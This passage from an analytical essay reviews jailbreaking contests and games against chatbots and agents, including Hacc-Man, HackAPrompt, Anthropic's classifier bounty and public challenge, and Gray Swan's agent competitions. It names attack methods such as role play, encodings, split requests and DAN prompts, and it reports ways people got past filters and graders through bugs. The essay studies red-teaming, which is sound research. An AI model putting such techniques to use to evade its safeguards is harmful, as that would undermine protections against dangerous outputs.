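Inie later helped build a jailbreaking game for studying how people solve these problems. *Hacc-Man* (Valentim, Falk and Inie, 2024) describes the game, which people can play in a 1980s-style arcade cabinet or online. The player picks one of six chatbots, each with its own challenge, such as making a children's storyteller swear or persuading a car dealership's chatbot to give away a car. Players can switch chatbots whenever they like and keep going as long as they want. A help button reveals the instructions the chatbot is supposed to follow.

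Valentim and colleagues wanted their game to warn people about fragile chatbots, make players feel more capable when using them, and collect players' strategies. They planned a public dataset of attempts, including the failures that screenshots leave out, linked to each player's age, gender and experience with language models. But the paper reports no results from players, so it provides no evidence yet that the game achieves these aims.

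The scoring also shows a limit of set goals. The designers entered acceptable answers in advance, and the software checks whether the chatbot has produced one. A player who got the car dealership's chatbot to write a love letter would score nothing, even if the response revealed a lot about the model.

HackAPrompt, a global competition in 2023, had an even narrower goal. According to Inie and colleagues, participants almost always had to make the model output "I have been PWNED". The ten levels differed in, for example, how the organisers filtered the input. No developer trains a model to refuse that phrase, so the contest was more about overriding instructions than obtaining forbidden content.

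Inie and colleagues raise the reasonable question of whether this goal influenced participants' strategies, but they don't test it. Valentim and colleagues raise a similarly reasonable question about Yu and colleagues' experiment, noting that using a single fake-news task "may or may not" have affected participants' approach.

### Anthropic's invited bounty

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, report a contest with much more serious targets, in which Anthropic challenged people to find a universal jailbreak that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The jailbreak had to get past filters Anthropic had built to check both what a user types and what the model writes.

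About 800 people applied, and Anthropic invited 405. It chose nearly all of them by having one of its models grade their written applications for effort, skill and ethics. Applicants could describe themselves as beginners, "part-time/hobbyists" or full-time bounty hunters. Most of those invited had attacked language models before, and a fair number belonged to the full-time group. The results combine all participants, so they can't be used to compare hobbyists with professionals.

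Only about 183 people became active, which Anthropic defined as sending at least 15 queries and triggering the filters at least three times. Over two months, participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), or about 26 hours per active participant. The researchers calibrated the estimate with survey answers from 69 participants, who may have overstated their hours.

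Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the jailbreak answered, and paid $95,000 in total. None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, even by a standard that required only half the detail of an unrestricted model's answers. By a stricter standard, the best participant answered six questions across all their reports.

However, the filters would have refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's Claude website, so they were far from ready for public use and their resistance to jailbreaks is less impressive.

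The scoring affected what participants submitted. Many of the best-scoring reports came from people who had asked vaguer, more innocent questions and received long technical answers. These answers contained enough of the expected terms to earn points, but Sharma and colleagues judged them much less useful to someone planning harm. They conclude that attackers target the weakest part of a system, which here seemed to be the grading.

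Willison was disappointed that the goal was a single universal jailbreak, because a method that got answers to only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. The bounty did pay for partial answers, so his objection applies better to the headline result than to the participants' incentives. How much partial answers matter depends on who receives them. An expert who is stuck on one step of making a weapon needs only one answer, but a beginner would need help with every step. If the chance of a detailed answer were 60% for each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten would be about 0.6%.

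### A week open to everyone

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to make a version of the system answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post updated with the results, reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours, or about 11 hours per participant. The participant count may leave out people who failed the first question, because the post also gives 339 as the number who passed it.

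Nobody passed all eight levels of Anthropic's challenge in the first five days. Four participants did on the sixth and seventh days, and one of them, a team of two, had a universal jailbreak. If Anthropic had ended the challenge on the fifth day, it could have announced that nobody had beaten the system.

On the third day of the week-long contest, Anthropic announced prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass every level and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. It eventually paid $55,000 to the four winners. The late successes may therefore have come from persistence, from the prize money, or from skilled people who joined only once there was a prize.

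Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants quickly learned from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to follow the instructions to find out. The company also left the filters unchanged all week, but in normal use it could investigate people who repeatedly triggered them and fix the weakness they had found. The challenge is good evidence that a crowd with fast feedback can eventually beat a fixed defence, but weaker evidence about a defence that changes in response.

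Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* later described the testing as "a bug bounty program" in which participants found one universal jailbreak. This summary omits that the invited group found none in two months, while the public found one in a week. The difference doesn't show that the public was better at jailbreaking, because the system had changed, the questions were different, and the public got quicker feedback.

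### Pliny's objection

Pliny entered the public challenge with a modified version of an old template. He told Latent Space that he had passed about four levels when a bug stopped the website from giving him new questions. He resubmitted his old answer, and the site kept passing him until he reached the end. He explained the bug on Twitter and posted a video. Anthropic fixed it and announced that there was still no winner, and he was back at the beginning.

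He then asked whether Anthropic would release the data it was "farming from the community for free", and said he would not continue unless it did. By his account, Anthropic added prize money but did not release the data, so he took no further part in the challenge.

Pliny also complained that the grader made many mistakes in both directions. Anthropic found that re-grading with improved methods would have changed the outcome of only 0.26% of submissions. But its published analysis focuses on cases where the grader refused to grade an answer, so it doesn't fully address his complaint.

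Pliny's demand matters for research as well as fairness. Without the attempts, outsiders can't see how many approaches people tried, how long they stuck with a failing one, or whether the prize changed what they did. Anthropic could release counts of the methods used and any failed attempts it had checked for dangerous content, though publishing successful attacks on questions about chemical weapons would be reckless. Pliny said a delay would be fine. He later ran his own track in HackAPrompt on the condition that the data would be public, and he says the organisers kept to it.

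### The largest contests of 2025 and 2026

The biggest contests have moved from chatbots to agents, AI systems that can use tools such as email. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a month-long competition in which people made 1.8 million attacks on agents built on 22 models. More than 60,000 attacks, about 3%, succeeded. The formula for independent attempts does not apply to that 3%, because it averages over models and people, and anyone who finds a working prompt can use it again.

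The prize pool was $171,800. Gray Swan, which hosted the contest, paid 161 people "out of thousands", so most participants got no reward for their persistence beyond any enjoyment they had. The top ten also got fast-tracked job interviews.

Gray Swan's *Latest News* page describes a contest, reported in March 2026, in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, an average of almost 600 each. All 13 models failed at least once. NIST, which helped to analyse the data, argues that such contests are a better measure of how defences will hold up against real adversaries. They are probably better than a fixed list of old attacks, because people adapt. But the organisers need to report how many attempts each model withstood, since almost any model will fail at least once after so many attempts.

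Gray Swan launched a challenge on 20 October 2026 to find new red teamers, and claims that its $300,000 in prize money is a record. It also says its redesigned website makes red teaming more accessible to people of all backgrounds.

Newcomers may still drop out early. HackerOne's *Inside the AI Red Teaming CTF* covers a ten-day "capture the flag" (CTF) contest in 2025, in which players solved set security challenges. Of the 504 people who registered, 217 played. Among active teams, 98.2% completed the introductory task but only 34.1% completed the last one. The decline could reflect difficulty, boredom or lack of time. Fewer than half of those invited to Anthropic's bounty became active, so contest results mostly describe people who like this kind of problem enough to continue.

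### Do fixed targets narrow the search?

A fixed target affects, almost by definition, which outputs people look for. Someone trying to make a model print "I have been PWNED" isn't looking for stereotypes and won't earn anything by finding one. A fixed target may also affect which methods people try.

Two studies show directly that people given a narrow target still use varied methods. Participants in Anthropic's bounty used role play, gradual escalation, encodings, requests split into harmless-looking parts, and help from other language models. The novices in Yu and colleagues' study also approached a single task in varied ways. But neither study had a group without a target, so the methods might have been more varied under free play.

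The bounty also gives direct evidence that incentives matter, since participants adapted their reports to the grading. But people who want to win will look for weaknesses anywhere, including in the contest itself. One participant found something the organisers hadn't asked about. Their report looked like a universal jailbreak at first, but it worked because an error in how Anthropic had installed the filters let the model continue briefly after a filter had flagged its answer. Pliny's discovery that he could pass levels with an old answer was also outside the rules.

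There is less evidence that free play widens the search. P07 and P13 show that play can lead people to results they weren't looking for, but not that it does so more often than a contest, or that the results are useful (a manly hug, for example, isn't a security flaw). P10 found it hard to think of things worth doing until somebody gave him a goal.

People who jailbreak outside contests also copy each other, which can narrow their search as much as a contest's rules can. *Do Anything Now* collected jailbreaks from the first year in which people shared them. Nobody had set a target, but people still produced many versions of the DAN prompt.

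Organisers can broaden a contest and still set goals. The 2025 agent contest offered prizes for speed, for the number of successes and for being the first to break a particular model in a particular way. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* says the multiple leaderboards were meant to encourage diverse strategies, but this is the organisers' stated intention, not a measured effect. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes public exercises with broader targets. One, in 2024, enrolled 457 US residents to elicit as many violations as possible from three models. Another, in Singapore, looked for cultural bias across nine countries and languages. Such goals let participants decide what a failure might look like, which is much closer to play than trying to elicit a fixed phrase.

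Narrow targets therefore seem likely to reduce the range of outputs people find, but it is not yet known whether they also reduce the range of methods. Organisers might cheaply avoid both problems by offering a prize for the best discovery that wasn't on their list.

### What a fair comparison would require

Comparing the 2022 interviews with the 2025 contests can't show how play and persistence affect what people find. The interviewees attacked weaker models for fun, while contest participants faced stronger safeguards, competed for money and got automatic feedback. Any of these factors could explain a difference in what the two groups found.

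A fair experiment would randomly assign similar people to free play, a single target or a choice of targets. Everyone would attack the same unchanging model for the same pay and length of time. The researchers would record every attempt, including unsuccessful ones. Judges who didn't know which group an attempt came from would then count the distinct methods and the distinct kinds of model failure. They would also need to rate how much each failure mattered, because otherwise a group could score highest by finding many trivial ones.

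Giving everyone the same amount of time would hide how long people want to continue, which is one of the most interesting differences. The researchers could measure this by leaving the model available after the paid session and seeing who stays. They would also have to decide whether participants could talk to each other, since so much hobbyist jailbreaking depends on borrowing from other people.

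Hacc-Man already has some of the necessary features, because it stores players' prompts and lets them continue as long as they like. Its designers could add a seventh opponent with no set challenge. They would then need people to read the results, because the software can detect only answers that somebody anticipated.
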